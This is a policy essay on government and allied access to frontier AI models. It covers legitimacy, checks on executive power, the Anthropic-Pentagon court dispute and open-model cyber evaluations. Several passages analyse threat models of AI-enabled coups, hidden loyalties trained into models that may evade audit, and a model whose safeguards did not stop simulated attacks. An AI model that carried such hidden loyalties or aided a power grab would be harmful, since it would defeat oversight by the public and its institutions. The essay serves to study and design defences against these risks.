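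The ratings, which the researchers call indicative, come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. A foreign intelligence service has better security than most of the evaluators the researchers had in mind, but it may also have stronger reasons to misuse what it gets.

The method still works for governments if access is based on the job the recipient has to do. A cyber agency looking for flaws in its own networks mainly needs to send queries to the model and would not need to read the weights. It could get hosted accounts for named staff, with a limit on queries to make distillation harder.

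Britain's AI Security Institute might need deeper access to test why a safeguard fails, but could get that without taking a copy of the model's weights. An international body that only warns its members about new models could receive just the test results, but would need strict rules about who reads them. A ministry that wants its own copy of the weights would first have to show that its data centre is at least as secure as the developer's.

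Hurel and colleagues also recommend login details that expire automatically and regular checks for dormant accounts. Both matter more as the number of recipients grows. If thirty governments each had 20 users and a tenth of them changed jobs every year, hosts would have to close about 60 accounts a year. Any account they missed would let a former official, or someone who had stolen the password, log in.

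## Legitimacy and checks on the abuse of power

Expiring logins keep thieves and former officials from using a model, but they don't stop a serving official from using authorized access to stay in power. Anyone proposing guaranteed access therefore has to explain why the recipient deserves it and who could stop the recipient from abusing it.

Four questions help to judge legitimacy, or whether a recipient deserves the model: who authorised the access, on what published grounds, who can contest it, and whether the people it affects have a say. In a June 2026 commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel asks much the same about the tiers of access that companies and governments have set up: who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are given less access. Belfield addresses the fourth question, arguing that advanced AI may change society so profoundly that it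 requires democratic consent.

### The four questions applied to each design

The American preview does poorly on most of these criteria. An elected president authorised it, but by executive order, without a vote in Congress. The government has published neither the threshold that brings a model into the scheme nor the framework for the review. Participation is officially voluntary for developers, but outsiders have no obvious way to challenge a decision about access. American voters can eventually replace the president, but people abroad can't, even though decisions about access also determine when their hospitals get better defences. A statute could fix all of these problems except foreigners' lack of a vote.

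Companies first offered Britain access to their models for testing. British ministers accepted and answer to Parliament for how AISI uses the access, so British voters have some say. But when the White House asked developers in September to make Britain wait, only an unnamed official explained the request, and AISI had nobody to appeal to.

The legitimacy of an arrangement among allies depends on how its members set it up. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was more open than the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter because its rules and list of countries were published. But countries in the middle tier had no vote on the list and no clear way to move up. A treaty ratified by several parliaments would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy, at least among the members' own citizens.

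An international body can have the widest authorisation, since every member signs the treaty, and it can publish its rules and hear appeals. Its weakness is that the public has little influence over it. A Kenyan voter could influence the body only through their government, whose delegate would cast one vote among many, and citizens of autocracies would lack even that indirect influence.

### The classified threshold

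Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, and that a government may have good reasons to see a model before release. She objects to how Executive Order 14409 arranges this early access. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government gets it before every other organisation and country, "on criteria that no one outside can see". She calls the wider trend securitisation, a term from security studies for treating an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures and a smaller circle of decision-makers.

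She also raises practical questions about the order. She asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether negotiators simply settled on that number, which is a fair question since an earlier draft allowed 90. She also asks whether officials may use the whole model or only examine the ability under review. She points out that "trusted partner" and "preview access" sound like technical levels of access but are political labels, because no one can tell from either term what the holder may do with the model.

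In Hurel's view, secrecy also weakens the companies. Without a shared public standard, each one negotiates with Washington alone, and a company that the government has just labelled a security risk is in no position to refuse. Others may not want to refuse, since close ties to the government could help them win contracts.

Hurel contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but the articles that give it this power are public, and companies can dispute what they mean.

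One objection is that some security criteria have to stay secret. If the NSA published the hacking tasks in its benchmark, a developer could train a model to fail them and stay under the threshold. Foreign agencies might also learn from the tasks which attacks worry the Americans most. Hurel concedes that parts of such a scheme may remain classified, but wants governments to publish what they can and build the rest on a common template.

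The reply is sound, but it justifies far less secrecy than the government has imposed. Knowing how long the review lasts, who runs it, what officials may do with the model or how to appeal would not help a developer cheat on the test. The comparison with the EU somewhat overstates its openness, because the AI Office is a market regulator and the NSA is an intelligence agency. European intelligence agencies would be very unlikely to publish their own hacking benchmarks either.

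### Three cases of abuse

Even a recipient with full legitimacy might be unable to stop an abuse of power. The table rates each design in three cases: people inside a company secretly use an unreleased model against the state; the head of the home government and a company's leaders misuse a model together; and an allied government misuses its access. The ratings are judgements, and they assume hosted access.

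| Who has guaranteed access | Company insiders act against the state | The home executive acts with a company | An ally misuses its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home executive alone | Good check, if agencies see the model in time | No check | Hardly arises |
| Allied governments as well | Useful second opinion, but no power to act | Weak check, until the allies lose access | Good check on attacks against the host, poor check on abuse at home |
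| International body as well | Slow check, through warnings to members | Weak check, and none if the home state can block a warning | Depends on who has the accounts |

The home executive is best placed to deal with company insiders. It can search offices and arrest people, and the preview gives its agencies some idea of what the model can do. That would help much less if the insiders used a model that the company never submitted, or had trained a hidden loyalty into the one it did. Davidson and colleagues think such loyalties could be very hard to detect. They want auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code and its full history. A 30-day preview to test hacking ability would not provide this access.

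Allied testers might catch something that American testers missed, but they would have to tell the US government and hope that it acted. An international body's staff could also warn its members. But if the board had to approve each warning, insiders abusing their power might finish before it voted.

Giving only the home government access to a frontier model does not guard against a plot that includes the president. Allied officials with access would be a better check because they would be outside the plot, would know what the model could do and might recognise its effects. But the conspirators would control the servers and could cut the allies off on the pretext of a security review.

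They could do the same to an international body. If the body also needed the home government's consent to issue a warning, the government would refuse. A body whose staff could publish on their own authority would be harder to silence than a single ally, although Washington could still stop paying its dues.

An ally might misuse its access to break into foreign networks or spy on its own journalists. If only the home executive has guaranteed access, this problem hardly arises, though an ally could still misuse an ordinary commercial account. Under an allied agreement, the United States, as host, would have strong reason to look for attacks on American banks and cut off the ally responsible. It would have less reason to protect the ally's journalists, especially if it needed that ally's military bases or chips. Other allies could not help much, because they would not see the logs of that ally's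 use.

If an international body let only its own staff use the model, member governments would have no accounts to misuse. If it gave accounts to members, it would need a way to suspend an account, and the accused government's allies would also have votes on the suspension.

### What a foreign government could do about a power grab

Allies are most valuable as a check when the home executive is the danger, but they would first have to detect a plot, which would be difficult. An ally with a frontier model knows what the model can do, but not what the White House is asking it to do, and most of the evidence would be in those requests. Even someone who could read them might be unsure. Davidson and colleagues note that some of the activity that could lead to a coup looks just like legal politics, such as lobbying, and that a pattern might appear only over many sessions.

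Another difficulty is that allies may be too slow to check an abuse of power. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law, and parliament voted to end it within hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that military commanders who refused orders probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The United States, South Korea's closest ally, had about 28,500 troops in the country but no advance notice, and could do little before Koreans had settled the matter.

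Forethought mentions the commanders because it worries that AI systems will replace soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an unlawful order. If that happened, a country would lose the check that worked in Seoul, and outside checks, even slow ones, would matter more.

An ally would be most useful before the plotters were ready. Forethought observes that takeovers typically need secrecy, because too many people would object if they knew. A credible warning from Britain or Australia could reach Congress, the courts and the press while they could still act. The prospect of exposure might also discourage opportunists. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who could seize power would try only if they happened to find an easy way.

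If the warning failed, the ally could still use the model to defend its own networks and elections, which would be important if the new rulers had ambitions abroad. But this would work only if the new rulers could not switch the model off.

Davidson and colleagues suggest giving allies a formal share in decisions through international agreements like the wartime Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a say over the use of the atomic bomb. That agreement is an odd model, because Britain soon lost its say, and a president planning a coup would presumably respect a foreign veto even less than Truman's officials did.

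### Whether a warning would itself be interference

Suppose that three weeks before a presidential election, British officials tell congressional Democrats that the White House is using a frontier model to manipulate voters. This would be a great service to the United States if the claim were true, but if it were false, a foreign government would have damaged one side in an American election. The White House would call it interference either way, and voters could not easily tell who was right because much of the evidence would be secret.

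This objection is serious because British officials answer to British voters, and a British government might have its own reasons for wanting a different president, such as a trade dispute. By the four questions above, Americans would not have authorised Britain to supervise the president and could not vote it out of that role.

International law leaves allies some room to act. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that coercion is what makes an intervention unlawful. Telling a legislature what a model can do is hardly coercion, while threatening to stop chip shipments unless a president resigned would be much closer to it. But a legal warning can still backfire if Americans resent the ally giving it more than they fear the danger it describes.

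The best answer is to get consent beforehand. Congress could approve an agreement that named the allied testers, specified what they could look for, and required them to report privately to a bipartisan committee. American testers could have the same rights in Britain. The British team would then be more like an outside auditor that Americans had chosen to hire.

Both parties might agree to this if neither knew who would hold the White House when the system was needed. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue, more generally, that even powerful leaders have reason to want protections against coups while they can't tell who will be in a position to seize power. A president with bad intentions could still shut the allied testers out, but Congress would notice and want to know why.

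### The Anthropic-Pentagon dispute

A company can also try to limit what its own government does with a model. Anthropic tried this, and the Pentagon's response is the best evidence of how well it works.

The facts come mostly from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use its model Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The ban on mass surveillance did not cover people of other nationalities, such as Canadians or Germans.

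The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then made formal designations under two laws, so two courts judged the dispute.

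The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government had justified its action only with a four-page memorandum, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security only days earlier. But nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

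On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority read a 2018 procurement law to cover the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops doing its job. The test, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions for ever.

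The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the other law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. The California court thought officials were punishing a critic, whereas the appeals court thought they were excluding a supplier that had rejected an essential contract term.

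The government has a good argument about legitimacy. Voters elect the president, and Congress can change surveillance law, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued for the America First Policy Institute that the California court had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander planning an operation needs to know the software will work. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

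Anthropic says it stated its limits openly, negotiated over them for months and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, so a requirement that use be "lawful" offered little protection. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, thought the 2018 law was about deliberate subversion. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

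Her warning seems right. The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer that keeps training its models and sets terms for their use, and few companies would risk the same treatment over two contract clauses. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

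Even if Anthropic wins, a company's refusal probably can't stop a government that has another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. But a refusal can alert the public to what a government wants to do with AI. Anthropic's refusal put the Pentagon's demand in the newspapers and its reasons before two courts.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who wrote the four-page memorandum, doubted whether Anthropic could be relied on not to disable its software. Allied ministries have had the same doubt about the Commerce Department since June.

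### Access for Congress, the courts and auditors

Much of the case for foreign recipients is that somebody outside the president's control should have the model. Congress and the courts are also outside that control, and their actions could not be called foreign interference. They have powers that no ally has. Congress can cut off a programme's money or remove a president, and a judge can order officials to stop.

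Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, discussed these checks in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She argued that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, and may not work against an executive with a vast and very fast AI workforce. She wants the legislature, the judiciary and investigative journalists to have the best models as well. She thinks narrow groups like these may be more important as checks than the public as a whole, and expects them to need AI just to keep up with the amount of information.

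Suppose an agency uses AI to produce 40,000 pages of legal justification for a new surveillance programme. A congressional committee with a dozen staff could not read them before the programme started. If the committee had a comparable model, it could at least find the pages that mattered and ask about them.

Besides giving these bodies a model, Forethought's 2026 proposals would require the government to log its use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious activity to congressional committees or to a body like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security work. Whistleblowers in that field would get better protection, especially for talking to Congress. Forethought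 also proposes giving lawmakers and judges more technical staff and custom tools, and reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995.

The logs may be the most important of these proposals. They would show what officials had asked a model to do, which an ally couldn't see from its own account. An AI's work could be easier to audit than the work of human staff, because AI creates records as it works and other AI systems can search them. Companies often can't do this audit themselves, because government contracts forbid them to keep the data.

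Some of these safeguards are also politically realistic. Forethought suggests adding provisions to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. It accepts that safeguards might slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers ones that would not leave the country much weaker against foreign rivals.

Domestic access would work well as a check on a president and a company acting together, provided Congress wanted to act. If the president's party controlled both chambers and its leaders were loyal or frightened, the committee might ignore the flags. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several people from every major party to have access. Courts are more independent but slow, and they can act only when somebody brings a case. The Anthropic rulings came six and seven months after the first designation, and a president seizing power would not need that long.

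More recipients at home would also mean more leaks, although a few cleared committee staff would add little to the risk.

The legislature and the courts would need their own contracts. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply the government version of Claude to all three branches through the General Services Administration, the executive's purchasing agency. Six months later the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A legislature that gets its models through the executive depends on it for access, much as an ally does, and may lose that access just when it needs to investigate the executive.

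Congress could avoid that by buying access directly and legally requiring the developer to supply it. Allies would still be useful if every branch of the American government came under the same control, because they would be the only outsiders with the model. They would also be the only recipients with much reason to object if a president used AI against foreigners with Congress's approval.

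## Whether sharing access reduces or entrenches one nation's advantage

An ally that used an American model to expose abuse in Washington would still depend on the United States for the next model, and would probably get it late. Sharing models sooner would shorten the delay, but it could also deepen the dependence, because a ministry with better models will build more of its work around them. Whether sharing narrows the American lead depends on which effect is larger.

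### How an access window becomes an advantage

Suppose a new frontier model appears at regular intervals. The home government gets each model immediately, and an ally gets it at the end of an access window. Until then, the ally is a generation behind. If the window is shorter than the interval, the share of time the ally spends behind is the length of the window divided by the length of the interval.

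| Interval between models | 30-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | One generation behind for a sixth of the time | One generation behind for half the time |
| 60 days | One generation behind for half the time | Always behind, by one generation half the time and by two the other half |

According to figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. At that pace, a 30-day window, the longest in the US executive order, would leave an ally behind for more than a third of the time. If a treaty fixed the window in days, that share would grow as developers released models faster, even if everyone complied. The parties could instead set the window as a share of the time between releases. If that share were a tenth, the ally would wait 18 days when models came out every 180 days, and six days when they came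 out every 60.

The arithmetic wrongly counts every generation of models as equally valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British testers had ever measured, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A month's wait mattered far more then than it would for a minor update. For some jobs, though, an older model is good enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an openly published Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

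Some gains from early access also last after others get the model. If an agency uses a new model on day 10 to break into a foreign ministry's network and leaves itself a hidden way back in, the ministry can't secure the network on day 30 just by getting the same model and repairing the original flaw. It also has to find the intruder. Defensive gains last too, because a network patched early stays patched.

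The largest omission is that a developer can use each model to build the next. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one did. A developer that has it alone for 30 days does 36 days' work at the old pace. If the model made research ten times as fast, the developer would do 300 days' work in the same month. These speeds are invented, but they show why Davidson and colleagues worry about short leads once AI automates research. Giving an allied ministry the model on day one would not close this part of the gap, because the ministry has no frontier laboratory to use it in.

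### The case that sharing spreads capability

If more countries had access, their users would find more flaws, train more staff and learn sooner what the models can do. Governments with the same model as Washington would also have less reason to fear what Washington might be hiding or to fund a rival.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the economic version of the argument in a tentative essay about whether the leader in AI could end up producing nearly everything. It argues that American AI will probably be most valuable when combined with resources that are mostly in other countries, such as factories, raw materials and manual workers. For example, an American system might teach workers in Germany to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots, and the ones they built next, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed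 to sell this help, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

Those robots would remain if Washington later withdrew the model, as would patched software and trained engineers. Access spreads capability most durably when it helps a country make something it can keep. An intelligence agency that uses a hosted model to sort each morning's intercepts keeps very little, and would have to go back to sorting them by hand if it lost access.

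### The case that sharing creates a lever

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains how a shared service can become a tool of coercion even if nobody designed it as one. Businesses converge on a few central hubs because hubs are efficient, and each new user makes leaving harder for the rest. Banks, for example, arrange international transfers through a single messaging network, SWIFT. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut users off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

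A government with legal power over the hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that power. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT to monitor banks and cut them off, as long as they agreed with each other. Washington could use the internet for surveillance even when its allies objected. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, called this "a home game for us". But in 2019 Washington had no institution that could require American internet companies to cut other countries off.

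The June 2026 cut-off suggests that export law may fill that gap for frontier AI. Whether or not the order would have survived in court, Anthropic obeyed it within hours. Hosted access also fits the other half of the theory, since the host can read its users' queries.

On this account, a generous sharing scheme would increase Washington's leverage over its allies. Before the scheme, Washington can only refuse an ally something it has never had, but five years in, Washington could take away a tool that the ally's cyber agency and hospitals use every day. Even unspoken, that threat could influence a minister about to vote on a digital tax.

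The theory fits AI imperfectly, though. A bank can't leave SWIFT on its own, because the other banks would still be on it, but a ministry can change its model supplier without asking anybody. Farrell and Newman say that the oil market is hard to weaponise because it has many suppliers and no single point of control. Frontier AI is somewhere between SWIFT and oil, depending on how good the alternatives are.

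### What the alternatives can do

An ally that lost American models would probably turn first to models with published weights, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) gives an official measure of how much worse off the ally would be for cyber work.

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading closed models but had overtaken GLM-5.2, which had been the best open model a month earlier. In the test on flaws in Chrome, it never took full control but scored 32% for partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times.

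The simulated network was easier to attack than a real company's because nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route for the attacker. Kimi K3's overall cyber score was also based only on the Chrome test, so it is less certain than other models' scores. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, and Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

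Other measurements from 2026 put the best open models between three and seven months behind closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the gap in general ability over the first months of the year. Raschka measured that gap again on 3 December by finding the day a public closed model first reached each open model's score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on cyber ability alone.

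| Measurement | What it covers | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |

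These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. All the comparisons also start from the day a closed model became public, so a company's own staff are further ahead than the table shows.

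Still, the gap between closed and open models limits the value of American permission. An ally that had to wait more than about three months for a closed model could do most of its general work just as well with an open one, without permission. For cyber defence the limit is more like half a year, so Washington's leverage is greatest there, and this is also the field where it has been least willing to share.

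The limit could change if Washington severely restricted hosted access. Open models improve partly because their makers can study closed ones, and Forethought notes that selling access lets foreign developers train on a model's outputs. Restrictions might therefore leave open models further behind and make permission to use closed ones more valuable. They might also fail, as an essay in Lawfare argues the controls on AI chips did, because the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of controls. The same essay reports that Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers compare models and switch between them, so these figures are weak evidence of how ministries would choose, but they show that cheap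 open models can gain users quickly.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts wide access to models below the frontier and selective access at the top. It similarly argues that American influence will last only while the gap is large and the terms of access are credible enough for allies to stay.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

A lever matters less if the lead behind it is temporary. Forethought's essay considers how it might not be.

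Economies have mostly grown exponentially, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. If AI could do nearly all work, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as its economy got bigger. The essay illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace of growth.

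If two countries start with outputs of 50 and 25 and follow the same growth rule, the second reaches only 33 by the time the first doubles to 100. When the first reaches 500, the second has about 45, and the ratio between them has grown from two to eleven.

The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth this much. Even if it did, countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the others while they traded with each other unless it first reached more than half. That is conceivable, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and the essay estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Another obstacle is that no country makes everything it needs. Replacing the Dutch machines that print chips would cost the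 United States a great deal, though a country that expected to double its output every year might accept a bad year.

Forethought finds copying the most convincing obstacle to a lasting lead. Followers can adopt what the leader had to invent. For example, OpenAI made similar systems easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with one graph. To stay ahead, the United States would have to stop its own companies from selling much of what foreigners most wanted to buy. Forethought doubts that a government would manage this unless it were unusually unified, perhaps because a small group had seized power.

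A binding promise of access would make that strategy harder by obliging the United States to keep selling, though how much harder is open to dispute. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that copying would decline sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would be left to spy or change employers. If so, hosted access might become one of the last ways for capability to spread, and the home government could cut it off.

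### National programmes and what they still depend on

Many governments have responded by trying to build their own AI. RUSI lists a European package for "technological sovereignty", a British industrial coalition that includes BAE Systems and promises a fully sovereign frontier model, and regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia.

These programmes start far behind. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. The cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. After three years it would be 8 to 43 times as high, so a programme with a fixed budget would fall behind however well it spent the money.

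Britain's planned public AI computing is far smaller than what frontier training may require. In January 2025 the government promised to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened that year with 5,448 processors. Twenty such machines would hold about 109,000. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of comparable processors, so Britain would have around 1% of the requirement at best. The processors also come from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government controls.

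The spending still has some value, because a hundred thousand chips could run a good open model for many civil servants, and no foreign government could switch it off by sending a letter. *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, an article in The Asset, concludes that America's closest allies should secure reliable access before they try to own a model.

Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that even the leaders, the United States and China, could not develop AI entirely alone. But mutual dependence is rarely equal. An ally that withholds its part of the supply chain puts pressure on a leader slowly, whereas the leader can cut off the ally's access to AI within hours.

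### Galileo and GPS

Europe has once before built its own version of an American system that it could use but not control. The US military built GPS for its own use and deliberately degraded the civilian signal, leaving it accurate to about 100 metres, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. European airlines and lorry drivers used GPS for free, but the Pentagon ran it and could have degraded or denied the signal again in a crisis.

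EU governments approved the development of Galileo in March 2002 over American objections. Two years later the two sides agreed on signals that would let Galileo and GPS work together. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after long delays and roughly €10 billion of spending. Receivers now commonly use both systems, so a European user who lost one would still have the other.

In that sense Galileo worked. By then the United States had also given up part of its leverage, announcing in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. It is hard to know how much Galileo influenced that decision, although the ability was probably easier to give up when it was about to become less useful.

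A European AI equivalent of Galileo would be much harder to keep current. Positioning is a fairly stable service, so a satellite system designed in 2002 was still useful in 2016. If a new frontier model appeared every 84 days, more than 60 generations would pass in the same period, and a language model that arrived 14 years late would be obsolete. A closer equivalent to Galileo is a maintained stock of open models and the computers to run them, which would give Europe a second source of AI, though of lower quality.

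### Where an allied club would draw the line

Galileo also shows how a group that forms to escape exclusion can exclude others. Britain helped pay for and build the system, but lost access to the encrypted service reserved for governments after it left the EU. It set aside £92 million to study a British alternative and dropped the plan in 2020. China joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, was kept out of the sensitive work, and completed its own worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020.

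Sharing American models with allies would also shift the divide between countries with access and those without. The allies that gained access would benefit greatly, but the countries still excluded would face a bloc instead of a single country, and the bloc might be harder to bargain with or catch up to. Forethought considers an American-led bloc that restricts access to AI in order to outgrow authoritarian countries the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world, partly because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

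The essay also gives the members of such a bloc a reason to hesitate. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology or a binding commitment might prevent this, but an ally with only revocable access would have good reason to wonder whether it would be left behind next.

China would probably respond to exclusion by becoming less dependent on foreign technology and finding its own ways to apply pressure. Farrell and Newman recount that Beijing reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips after Washington moved in 2018 to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers. China can also retaliate now. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Farrell cites the US secretary of state's complaint that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths, a group of metals that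 many electronic products need. If a club shared models among its members while denying China chips, China could interrupt its supply of these metals.

Countries outside both camps have an easier choice because they can take what each side offers. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. Published weights suit such countries because nobody can recall them. These countries would still need chips and help with the next version, so Beijing could gain influence too, but it could not turn off the copies already in use.

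Allies may also hedge. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Farrell and Newman expected American power over financial networks to erode fastest if allies left, because allies control other important hubs or could credibly create them. The same is true of AI, where the Netherlands and Taiwan matter more to American developers than most rival countries do.

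### The case for a democratic lead

Some people think the United States and its allies should have a large advantage in AI and try to keep it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that supported it. Anthropic would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

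Its starting point is that somebody will lead. If the leader is an autocracy, it could use AI for surveillance and repression at home and for coercion abroad, and its own citizens would have no lawful way to stop it. A democratic leader at least has elections, courts and newspapers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved all three. A comfortable lead might also make it easier to be cautious. A developer whose closest rival is a year behind can stop for two months to fix a dangerous flaw. When the best open model is 93 days behind, a six-week delay like the one Anthropic announced in November uses up nearly half the lead.

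One objection is that a large lead makes the leader's own institutions more worth capturing. Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios take place in whichever country is ahead, and a democracy that was ahead would keep its lead even if it stopped being a democracy. A rival that expected to stay behind permanently might also steal, sabotage or race harder, which would use up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Forethought adds that a temporary lead could become permanent even if nobody planned it. A country that was far ahead when using energy and materials in space became practical could claim most of them, and others could not catch up afterwards by copying.

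The argument also depends on a coalition of democracies, which is not the same as a list of American allies. The 2025 export framework put both Poland and India, the world's largest democracy, in its middle tier. A coalition based on military alliances would also leave out Brazil and South Africa. Voters in those countries would have as little say over the coalition's models as British voters have over the US government's.

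The case for a democratic lead in AI is also a case for wide hosted access among democracies and against making that access easy to revoke. Amodei's coalition would attract members by offering them the benefits of AI, but countries have little reason to join if one member can withdraw the offer overnight. In June 2026 the United States cut off every other democracy from its best models in a single evening, while anyone could still download the best Chinese models.
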